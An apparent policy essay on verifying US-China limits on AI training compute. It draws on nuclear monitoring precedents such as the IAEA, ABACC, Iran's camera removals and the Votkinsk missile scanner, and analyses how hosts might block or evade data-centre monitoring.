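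The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and most of them already work. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. Host countries own and operate the stations, while a central organisation in Vienna sets the technical standards, certifies the stations and collects the data. The treaty gives every member equal access to all the raw and analysed data. The organisation may report that something happened at a certain place and time, but the member states decide for themselves whether it was a nuclear explosion.

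The network has operated for decades even though the treaty has never come into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so governments have been sharing the less intrusive measurements without yet having to admit inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants to compare the operators' books with the material they find. Between visits, the agency relies largely on its own cameras and seals. The host can object to individual inspectors, and the agency has to protect commercial secrets. Most member states receive only the agency's conclusions, not the detailed readings, though its 35-state Board of Governors can receive specific findings.

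The Argentine-Brazilian agency, known as ABACC, is the closest of the three to a joint body set up by rivals. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that alarmed the other, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they founded the agency in 1991. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. A further agreement brought in the IAEA. The two agencies coordinate their inspections and share some equipment, such as cameras, but each draws its own conclusions.

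| | Test-ban network | IAEA | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equipment | The host country | Mostly the IAEA, which shares some devices with states or regional agencies | ABACC or the IAEA, with some devices in common use |
| Who pays | The members pay for most stations; hosts bear most of the running costs of the auxiliary seismic ones | The members; an inspected state also bears its own costs | Argentina and Brazil, in equal shares |
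| Legal immunities | Agreements with host countries protect the organisation's staff and property | Inspectors have immunities, and hosts may not search or confiscate the agency's property | A separate protocol between the two governments |
| Who gets the data | All members | IAEA staff who need them; the Board can receive specific findings | ABACC, the two governments and the IAEA, in confidence |

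The test-ban network relies on the seismic waves that an underground explosion sends through many countries, so a dishonest host could silence its own station without hiding the event. A training run produces no such waves, so its sensors have to be at the data centre, where the host is also the party with something to hide. The test-ban model is better suited to the reference servers used for location checks. Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could each own a server that timed the replies of chips in Malaysia, and all of them could receive all the results.

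The IAEA's arrangements are a closer match for power meters, cameras and seals on chip racks. But the agency is an imperfect precedent, because it was set up to watch countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian plants to offer for its inspection. When Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles, they used their own inspectors and satellites. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of checking missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

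ABACC at least shows that two rivals can inspect each other through a joint agency and have an international agency provide a second check. It also had to deal with trade secrets. In 2004, Brazil put up panels to hide the design of its uranium centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, and Brazil and the IAEA settled on a limited view of the surrounding pipes and equipment. A tap that hands over only hashes similarly limits what inspectors can see. But Argentina and Brazil had already begun to make peace when they set up ABACC, and neither was racing the other for a technology that it thought would decide the balance of world power.

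### What third parties gain and lose

Baker and colleagues see a trade-off in using third parties. A government will probably find it easier to admit inspectors from an international agency or a neutral country than from its main rival. But a new body takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of the major states.

The first advantage concerns domestic politics as well as security. A Chinese leader could present a visit by an international agency as equal treatment under a common rule, and a visit by the US Commerce Department as a humiliation. However, China has less experience than the United States with outsiders in its AI companies. According to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express, current Chinese rules give an independent evaluator no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

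A third party also needs skilled people who do not depend on the companies or governments under inspection, and such people are scarce in AI. An agency could hire former employees of the leading laboratories, but most of them are in two rival countries, and each country would question the loyalties of inspectors from the other. ABACC has inspectors from each country inspect the other country's plants. A joint AI agency could do the same, but this would be rather like having the two rivals inspect each other in the agency's name.

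Nuclear history suggests that setting up such bodies is slow. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in 1953, and it was founded four years later, but its standard agreement for inspecting all the nuclear material in a country dates from the early 1970s. ABACC, which had only two governments to satisfy, began its full arrangement with the IAEA less than three years after it was founded. For AI, if the hardware needs several years of development anyway, governments could set up the agency in the meantime, so the institution may not be what causes the delay.

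It is harder for an international agency to make up for having no spy satellites or agents of its own to look for undeclared data centres. It can buy commercial images and ask its members for intelligence. In 1993, the United States showed satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea to the IAEA's board. The agency could not have taken these photographs itself.

Members choose what to pass on, however, and they can be wrong. In 2003, the IAEA found that documents supplied by the United States about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. No national agency could have done this as credibly, since a rival's denial would have convinced few people. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence hard to verify, so an AI agency would need staff who could test a tip about a hidden data centre before acting on it, and the right to visit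 the site.

Combining a third-party agency with national intelligence could keep most of the benefits of both. The agency would handle the sensors and publish its verdicts, while the United States and China kept using their own intelligence. If an American satellite found a large building with unexplained power lines and cooling towers in western China, Washington could ask the agency to inspect it. The agency would be slower than an intelligence service, but other countries would be more likely to believe its findings.

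### What small states would want to see

Most countries will never have a frontier AI developer, but they would share the harm if an AI accident spread across borders. Some also host data centres for foreign companies. Under an agreement between the United States and China, these host countries might have to accept sensors without learning much from them.

Scher and colleagues would let important states join the council, and mention security and access to AI infrastructure as rewards for the rest. Their main proposal says less about how ordinary members would know that the two leaders were keeping to the limit. A country such as Malaysia might reasonably ask for that assurance before letting inspectors count its chips. It might also worry that American or Chinese monitors would use what they learned about its customers for commercial purposes.

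The test-ban network gives small states a better deal. They own the stations on their soil and receive data from the whole network, along with analyses from Vienna that few of them could produce alone. The data have other uses, such as tsunami warnings, which give governments with little interest in nuclear tests a reason to keep the stations running.

AI monitors could not share everything in this way. Raw power readings can show how busy a company is, and detailed network data might reveal its methods. The more countries receive such data, the more likely a leak becomes. Governments could sort the data by sensitivity:

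- All members could receive the list of declared sites, the number of chips at each, the number of checks and the verdicts.
- All members could keep copies of the hashes. These would not show what the chips had done, but they would prevent the two leaders from quietly agreeing to replace an embarrassing record.
- The host country could see the power and traffic readings from its own soil.
- The plaintext would stay in the trusted cluster.

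Governments that use the same data centres for military work might still be unwilling to share site locations and chip counts. But if small states receive only a yearly statement that there are no problems, they will be like METR's readers at Anthropic, who got the conclusion without most of the evidence.

Broader access would also address Baker and colleagues' concern that verification can concentrate information and power. They are particularly cautious about devices that can enforce a rule as well as check it, for example by stopping a chip. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. If only the United States and China had to approve, they could switch off a data centre in Malaysia that both objected to.

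### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which would have to found most of these institutions, have begun to talk about AI, though on simpler matters. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired a first round in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan.

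Both governments made the plan official during President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). UDN reported that the next round would be on 27 November.

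When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

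Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise would be hard to monitor anyway, because a meter on a data centre cannot show whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it. Harack and colleagues also see the least prospect of verification in military uses.

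The incident channel requires no foreign equipment, but each government would have to know what its own companies are doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need rules obliging major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and probably hire technical staff. Those staff could form the beginnings of a monitoring agency, since they would already be receiving sensitive reports and deciding what to pass on.

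Neither the United States nor China is well prepared for this. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin's Project Syndicate commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has stricter rules but divides supervision among several ministries and has no comparable centre. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

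David Sacks, one of Trump's leading advisers on AI, said in September that it would be impossible to check whether China was keeping any AI commitment. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is right that limits on what data centres compute cannot be verified today, according to the table by Harack and colleagues, but they think five years of work could change that. That work would have to begin before there was a treaty to verify.

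IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together. There is some interest on the Chinese side as well. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for third-party tests and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong thinks the developer should not be the only one to hold these records.

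### A joint paper from both countries

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the non-profit Safe AI Forum released *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It draws on earlier cooperation between the US and China and examines how general goals for AI safety can become specific, checkable claims.

They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and present the three approaches as complementary. The other proposals make roughly the same division. Inspectors and auditors can oversee a company, cryptography can prove a statement about a computation, and equipment in or around the data centre can record what the chips do. Combining the approaches makes sense because each can cover gaps in the others. For example, a cryptographic proof about one model gives no information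 about the chips next door, but a power meter may show that they are busy.

The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Joint ownership alone would not be enough, because if American engineers design a tap and China pays for half of it, China still has to find out whether the design contains a trap. If Chinese engineers help design it from the start, they know why each component is there and can build their own copy for comparison. Joint research could begin on a test rack with an unimportant model, without giving either government access to a working data centre.

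Shared work on AI hardware has its own risks. Engineers who learn how to detect violations also learn how to hide them, and American officials may see the work as a way around export controls. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry.

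## What happens when a host blocks access or withdraws

Cameras, network taps and sealed rooms work only as long as the host government allows it. A host can stop cooperating without announcing it, and the early steps can look like ordinary inefficiency.

| What the host does | What the verifier loses | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delays visas and repairs | Readings from any device that breaks | A slow ministry or a missing spare part |
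| Withholds recordings | Current knowledge, although the record may still exist | A legal dispute |
| Cuts the power or the data link | New readings, unless the devices have batteries and memory | A storm or a damaged cable |
| Removes the devices | All later readings, for good | Building work, if the host puts them back soon |
| Seizes the site | The devices and everything stored there | Hardly any |

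### Iran's recordings and cameras

Iran has taken most of these steps since 2021. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers, it accepted extra monitoring by the IAEA beyond its ordinary inspection duties. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran later told the agency it would stop the extra measures on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

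Two days before that date, the two sides reached a compromise. The agency's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran. Iran promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and to delete them if it did not, according to The Iran Primer. Iran was therefore using recordings from the agency's own cameras to bargain with the United States.

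The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June. The day after it expired, Iran still had not replied to a letter asking what would happen next, according to another IAEA report of the same title (2021). In practice, Iran kept letting technicians service the equipment every three months and left the data under the agency's seal.

In June 2021, an incident that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges. Iran removed the four International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cameras there, and the agency found them destroyed or damaged, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. The agency could not install replacements until December, and it could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

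On 8 June 2022, Iran announced that it would remove the extra equipment, including 27 cameras. The same day, the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran. According to the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the devices within three to four weeks. After that, it would need much stricter inspections to catch up.

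The cut-off was only partial. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that the removal did not include about 40 cameras covered by Iran's ordinary inspection agreement. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants but could no longer count new centrifuges. An AI verifier would be in a similar position if it could still monitor the declared data centres but no longer knew how many chips the country was making.

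Iran paid little for this at first. It was already under heavy American sanctions, so there was not much left to threaten it with.

### Iran since the strikes of 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. Iran and the agency signed a new agreement on inspections in Cairo in September, but Iran declared it terminated in November after the agency's board passed another resolution. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026.

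The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer give the size or whereabouts of Iran's uranium stockpile. The stockpile included an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. The June 2025 attacks left 13 of those facilities undamaged, but in the months before the June 2026 report the agency had access only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

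The agency turned to commercial satellite images, which showed damaged buildings and regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images also showed activity at two enrichment sites. Without access, the agency could not confirm what the activity was for, according to Newsday. It does not know exactly where one of the declared enrichment plants is.

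Each side blames the other for the loss of knowledge. Iran's ambassador in Vienna attributes it to the bombing of sites that were then under inspection, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. In September 2026 the European Union replied through its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that no technical reason prevents the inspectors from returning. Both claims may well be true, since the attacks started the gap in knowledge and Iran's refusal to let inspectors return has prolonged it.

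Iran now makes access conditional on an end to the war. Its deputy foreign minister also suspects that the agency wants to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons worked, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency still had no access to the bombed sites as of 19 November 2026.

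The consequences for Iran have grown, but slowly. UN sanctions returned in September 2025. A year later the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It is impossible to tell how much of this was a response to Iran blocking inspectors and how much was a response to it enriching uranium.

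### The Russian stations that went silent

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people. Two days later, two Russian stations in the test-ban network, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on radioactive particles. Two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The operators reported communication and network problems.

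Other stations had recorded the blast, but the network lost air samples that might have shown what had exploded. Russia's own weather service later published a list of short-lived radioactive isotopes found in the area, which pointed to a nuclear reactor. In October, the United States said the accident had happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

By 20 August, two of the stations were working again and had begun to send the missing data. Russia faced almost no consequences apart from some bad publicity. A deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary, and since the treaty was not in force, nobody could demand an inspection.

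It is suspicious that four stations failed within days of a secret accident, but this does not prove that anyone ordered the failures. Leaving a treaty and cutting off its monitors are also separate decisions. Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running.

### The listening posts of 1979

During the 1970s the United States ran two listening posts in northern Iran, at Behshahr and Kabkan. They picked up radio signals from Soviet missiles launched in Kazakhstan, which helped American analysts estimate the missiles' size and performance. The Iranian revolution closed both posts by early March 1979, as the United States and the Soviet Union were completing SALT II, a treaty to limit such missiles.

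The monitoring failed because of a revolution in Iran, which was not a party to the treaty. The Soviet Union, the country being monitored, had done nothing to break the treaty. Monitoring that depends on a trusted cluster in a neutral country could fail in the same way.

American satellites, ships and radars still covered part of each missile's flight. Defense Secretary Harold Brown estimated that it would take about a year to recover enough capability to verify the treaty. The United States also wanted to fly spy planes from Turkey, but Turkey would agree only if Moscow did not object. The replacement therefore depended on both another host and the country being monitored.

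China, which was then hostile to the Soviet Union, was more helpful. Around 1980, stations with American equipment and Chinese staff opened at Korla and Qitai in Xinjiang, and the two governments shared the data. The stations restored part of what the United States had lost.

It is hard to identify any penalty Iran suffered for closing the posts. American sanctions followed the seizure of the US embassy in November 1979. In the meantime, doubts about verification gave the treaty's opponents in the Senate another argument. The Senate never ratified the treaty, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan mattered more than these doubts.

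### Three devices and one order

Engineers usually protect a system against failure by adding spare parts. Suppose a data centre has three monitoring devices that each work 95 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be down at once 0.0125 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or just over an hour a year.

A government can stop all three devices with one order. If it does so for a fraction q of the time, and each device is otherwise down 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three are down at any given moment is q + (1 − q) × 0.05³. Even if q is only 1 per cent, or less than four days a year, the total is about 1.01 per cent. Adding ten more devices in the same building could not bring it below 1 per cent, because the same order would stop them too.

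The spare devices are still worth having because they make accidental blackouts rare and help if the host can interfere with only some of the devices. But protection against the host's decision to block access or withdraw has to come from outside its territory, or from consequences it wants to avoid.

### How long the others have to respond

The time available depends on how fast the unmonitored chips can compute. Take 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 per cent of full speed:

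100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The table gives the time for other totals and other numbers of chips.

| Training run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's proposed treaty | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's notification threshold | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
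| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |

Within those 29 days, other governments have to notice the gap, rule out a fault, agree on a response and make it work. They would have only 12 days if the chips were two and a half times as fast. They would also have less time if the host did most of a permitted run under observation and cut off the monitors only for the last part.

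Past responses have taken much longer. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council about 15 months after the agency lost access, long enough for 15 training runs of this size. The US Commerce Department took even longer to act against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, after visiting it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. An AI treaty with the same clause would give a departing member time for three runs, unless the monitors stayed in place during the notice period.

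Export controls would not stop chips that are already installed. An American operator in Abu Dhabi could shut them down within minutes, as long as it still had staff there or remote access. The United States would have no such operator in China. A treaty could require chips that stop working unless they receive a new permit every week or two, so that a cut-off would also stop the computing. China would be unlikely to accept this, since it suspected a backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip.

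Computation also leaves less for returning inspectors to examine than uranium does. They can weigh whatever material they find at Isfahan, but in a data centre they will find the same chips as before and cannot tell what those chips computed in the meantime unless someone kept honest records.

### When silence counts as evidence

A cheating host can either falsify the readings or stop them, and falsifying them is harder. In Cankaya's design, if a prover disabled the verifier's equipment, the verifier would notice because the expected hashes would stop arriving. To go undetected, the prover would have to make the equipment produce plausible false hashes.

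How much a missing reading reveals depends on how often readings go missing when the host is honest. Suppose that a verifier initially puts the chance of cheating at 1 per cent, and that a cheating host would have a 50 per cent chance of silencing the devices. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives these results:

| What has stopped | How often this happens with an honest host | Chance that the host is cheating |
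|---|---|---|
| One device | 5% | 9% |
| All three, if their faults are always unrelated | 0.0125% | 98% |
| All three, if power failures and the like stop them together 1% of the time | About 1% | 33% |

In the last two rows the verifier sees the same thing, but the conclusion changes from near-certainty to one chance in three. To know which row applies, the verifier needs a record of innocent failures at that site, preferably from several years before any crisis. Giving the devices separate power supplies and data links also helps, because one innocent fault will then rarely stop them all.

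Timing matters too. Devices that fail during a storm are less suspicious than devices that fail the week after a large delivery of chips.

### A rule for faults

Probabilities alone won't settle a dispute between governments, because each will start with a different level of suspicion. Cankaya wants a procedure for mismatches in which the prover would disclose more and more until both sides could attribute the problem to error or malice. He does not specify the procedure further in his draft. He warns against acting on ambiguous technical signs and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

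It may be impossible to establish a motive within 29 days, so a rule could use deadlines instead. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, it might work like this:

1. If a link fails, the devices keep recording on batteries and send the missing readings later, as the Russian stations did.
2. The host reports the fault within a day. Inspectors with standing visas replace the device from a store of spares on the site.
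3. If the gap lasts three days, the host switches off the affected chips until the monitoring works again.
4. If the chips are still running after ten days, the other members may treat the gap as a violation, whatever caused it.

At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP in three days and 3.5 × 10^25 in ten days. A treaty with a lower limit, such as MIRI's, would need deadlines measured in hours.

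Outsiders can partly check the third step. Nearly all the power a hall of this size draws becomes heat, so a satellite with an infrared camera should be able to detect whether a known site has gone cold.

However, a verifier that owns the taps could abuse such a rule by making them fail on purpose, forcing a rival to switch off an expensive data centre. The rule would therefore have to let the host keep computing if the replacement device also failed and the verifier was clearly at fault. Someone would again have to decide who was at fault, but they would be judging equipment that both sides could examine rather than a government's intentions.

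### What outsiders can still see

After a host blocks access or withdraws, the verifier can still use the methods that need no permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five of them and ways to evade each one.

| Method | What it could show after a cut-off | How a host could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | New buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
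| Energy data | Roughly how much computing a site can do | Put the data centre in a power plant, or disguise its consumption |
| Informants | What the chips are doing, and why | Keep the group small and cut off its contact with outsiders |
| Customs records | Unexplained deliveries of chips | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| Financial records | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |

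These methods work much better on a data centre that the verifier already knows. The verifier has the last chip count, and satellites can show whether the site is still hot and whether trucks are arriving. Epoch AI already uses satellite images of cooling equipment, along with permits and company statements, to estimate the power of large data centres. The verifier can use a power estimate to calculate an upper limit on the computing done there. For 100,000 chips like those above, running at full speed, the limit grows by about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP for every day without monitoring.

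Governments could get energy data by spying on the electricity grid or placing devices to measure it. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

An informant could reveal what the chips are doing, which heat and power readings cannot. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding informants, and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people shared $83 million. But a Chinese or Iranian engineer who contacts a foreign government runs a much greater risk than an employee of an American bank. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with staff, but a host that has expelled the inspectors is unlikely to allow them.

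The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, when asked about the reward, said the best and most credible information comes from inspectors. He has an interest in saying so, but the public record from Iran supports him, since the agency still cannot say where the uranium is after more than a year of satellite images and intense interest from several intelligence services.

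Wasil and colleagues call these methods a valuable starting point. The methods can show that a large site is still running, which may be enough to justify a response if the treaty requires unmonitored chips to be off. If the treaty allows them to run, outsiders probably won't be able to tell whether the site is complying.

### Attacks on data centres

A host can also lose control of a site. In March 2026, after the war with Iran began, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Emirates' Barakah nuclear plant on 17 May, and that the plant then needed diesel generators.

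An attack on the power supply or the cables can stop the monitoring equipment from reporting while leaving most of the chips intact. The host may then repair the data centre before it lets foreign inspectors back in. It can justify the delay on security grounds, since the inspectors would see which weapons had worked and which parts of the site were most vulnerable. The monitoring body may also keep its own staff away, as the IAEA did in Iran.

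The records also pose a risk, because an attacker could use a verifier's list of declared data centres and their chip counts to choose targets. MIRI's proposal to move chips into fewer sites would shorten the list and make each site on it a more valuable target. Governments might be more willing to declare their sites if they also promised not to attack each other's. India and Pakistan made such a promise about their nuclear installations in 1988 and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even though they have fought since then.

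### How the four arrangements hold up

The four arrangements leave a verifier with different things after a cut-off.

| Who monitors | What the host can stop | What outsiders keep |
|---|---|---|
| The host itself | Its reports | Old reports and the chip sellers' records |
| The country that supplies the chips | Site visits, customer records and the chips' replies to location checks | Sales records, control of future shipments and sometimes control of the operator |
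| A rival with its own equipment | Every new reading from inside | Hashes already sent abroad, its own intelligence and the power to expel the other side's equipment |
| A joint or third-party body | Every new reading, and the inspectors' visas | Copies of earlier records in other countries and a finding that others may believe |

Self-monitoring depends most on the host's goodwill, but foreign governments also lose the least if the host withdraws, because they only had its reports. The host's regulator can lose access too. If an American company stores a Malaysian data centre's logs in Virginia, the US government could order it to stop sharing them with the Malaysian regulator.

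When a host blocks access or withdraws, the supplier is in the best position to respond, particularly if one of its own companies runs the site. It can withhold the next shipment without entering the building, though this gives it little power over China.

Rivals that host each other's monitoring equipment get the most detailed information while the system works, but if one blocks access, the second loses nearly all of it at once. The second could expel the first's equipment in return, but then neither could monitor the other. The threat of retaliation therefore deters only a government that wants to keep monitoring its rival. A government that has decided to race may gladly accept that loss.

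A third-party body can't respond by withholding chips or expelling equipment, because it supplies no chips and hosts no equipment. It can report quickly and credibly that its devices have stopped, which makes the facts harder to dispute. Its members still have to act, and in Iran's case they disagreed for years.

### Spreading the equipment across several countries

Equipment in other countries helps when it can work from a distance. At Nyonoksa, sensors beyond the silenced stations recorded the explosion. Whether one host can block a location check depends largely on how many reference servers have to take part. If a check needs replies to two particular servers, either server's host country can stop it. If replies to any two of five servers are enough, four hosts would have to withdraw to stop the check.

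Adding hosts makes a system safer only if it can work without some of them. Copies of old records benefit most from additional hosts. Suppose that five countries each have a 2 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that all five withdraw that year is about three in a billion. But if the rules require all five to agree before anyone can open a record, the chance that at least one is missing is almost 10 per cent.

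It is also optimistic to assume that the hosts would decide independently. The five countries might all depend on American security guarantees or Chinese trade, and pressure from Washington or Beijing might lead several of them to block access or withdraw together. Choosing hosts with different allies would help, as the United States found when it used sites in China to replace some of the coverage it had lost in Iran.

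None of this replaces a sensor that has to be inside the data centre, such as a network tap. If a tap in Indiana stops recording, no new data is added to the copies in Switzerland.

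## Whether each side can trust equipment it does not control

The verifier has to know that a monitoring device's readings are true. For a power meter in a foreign data centre, this means knowing that the meter measures the real current, that nobody has replaced its software, and that the signal comes from the meter and not from a recording. Arms controllers call this assurance authentication. They use the term certification for the assurance the host needs, which is that the device is safe to run, collects only what the two sides agreed, and contains no hidden transmitter or switch that could damage the site.

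Supplying the monitoring equipment reassures only the side that supplies it. If the United States supplies the meter for a Chinese data centre, it knows who wrote the software, but Chinese engineers have to wonder whether the meter also records small changes in the current that reveal what the chips are computing. If China supplies the meter, the Americans have to wonder whether it shows 150 megawatts when the hall draws 200. A meter from a third country may worry both sides, since either could have bribed or hacked the manufacturer.

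Each side also wants to be the last to handle the device. After Chinese engineers have certified an American meter, they won't want the Americans to open it again, because the Americans might add something. The Americans will want to check it after certification, in case the Chinese engineers changed something.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem since the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which left a factory at Votkinsk in closed canisters on railcars. The two looked alike from outside. The SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. American inspectors had to detect that difference inside a sealed canister, and the Soviet Union wanted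 them to learn as little else as possible.

Soviet negotiators proposed letting inspectors use approved sensors and imaging devices. The United States supplied CargoScan, an X-ray scanner for whole railcars. According to FAS, several steps had to be completed before anyone could scan a missile. Soviet officials first had to approve the scanner's technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings for it. The Americans then had to ship and test the scanner, and Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and operating procedures. A memorandum of December 1989 authorised the monitoring equipment at Votkinsk and at Magna, Utah, where Soviet inspectors watched an American plant.

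The two sides still disagreed about whether the scanner was ready. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about data storage on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety, according to FAS. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the Soviets wanted to be sure the machine would not photograph more of the missile than it needed to measure its dimensions.

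On 1 March the American commander asked to scan a railcar and the Soviets refused. The railcar waited for eight days in a building inside the American compound, under constant observation. On 9 March the Soviets took it away unscanned and sent out two more. The Americans used older methods instead, measuring the railcars by hand and having the first canister opened so they could look inside. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and, in the American account, left the scanner as capable as the memorandum required. The scanner was in use by the end of the month.

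The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the dispute a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

Votkinsk is good evidence that a rival will accept a machine it did not build, on its own soil, next to its most secret products. But the machine was used to check only one narrow question, the host had approved it in stages, and the inspectors could open a canister when the machine was unavailable. Disputes under an AI treaty would have to be resolved faster. The one at Votkinsk took about a month, long enough for 100,000 chips to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

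### A red or green light for plutonium

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. It was meant to carry out promises by Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin about international checks on material from nuclear weapons (Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*). The plutonium would often still be in the shape of weapon parts. Ordinary inspection was unsuitable because an exact measurement of such a part could reveal how the weapon worked.

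The experts' answer was an information barrier, an enclosed computer between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the radiation in full, the computer compares the result with limits both sides have agreed on, and the inspector sees only a red or green light. The three main questions for plutonium were whether it was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

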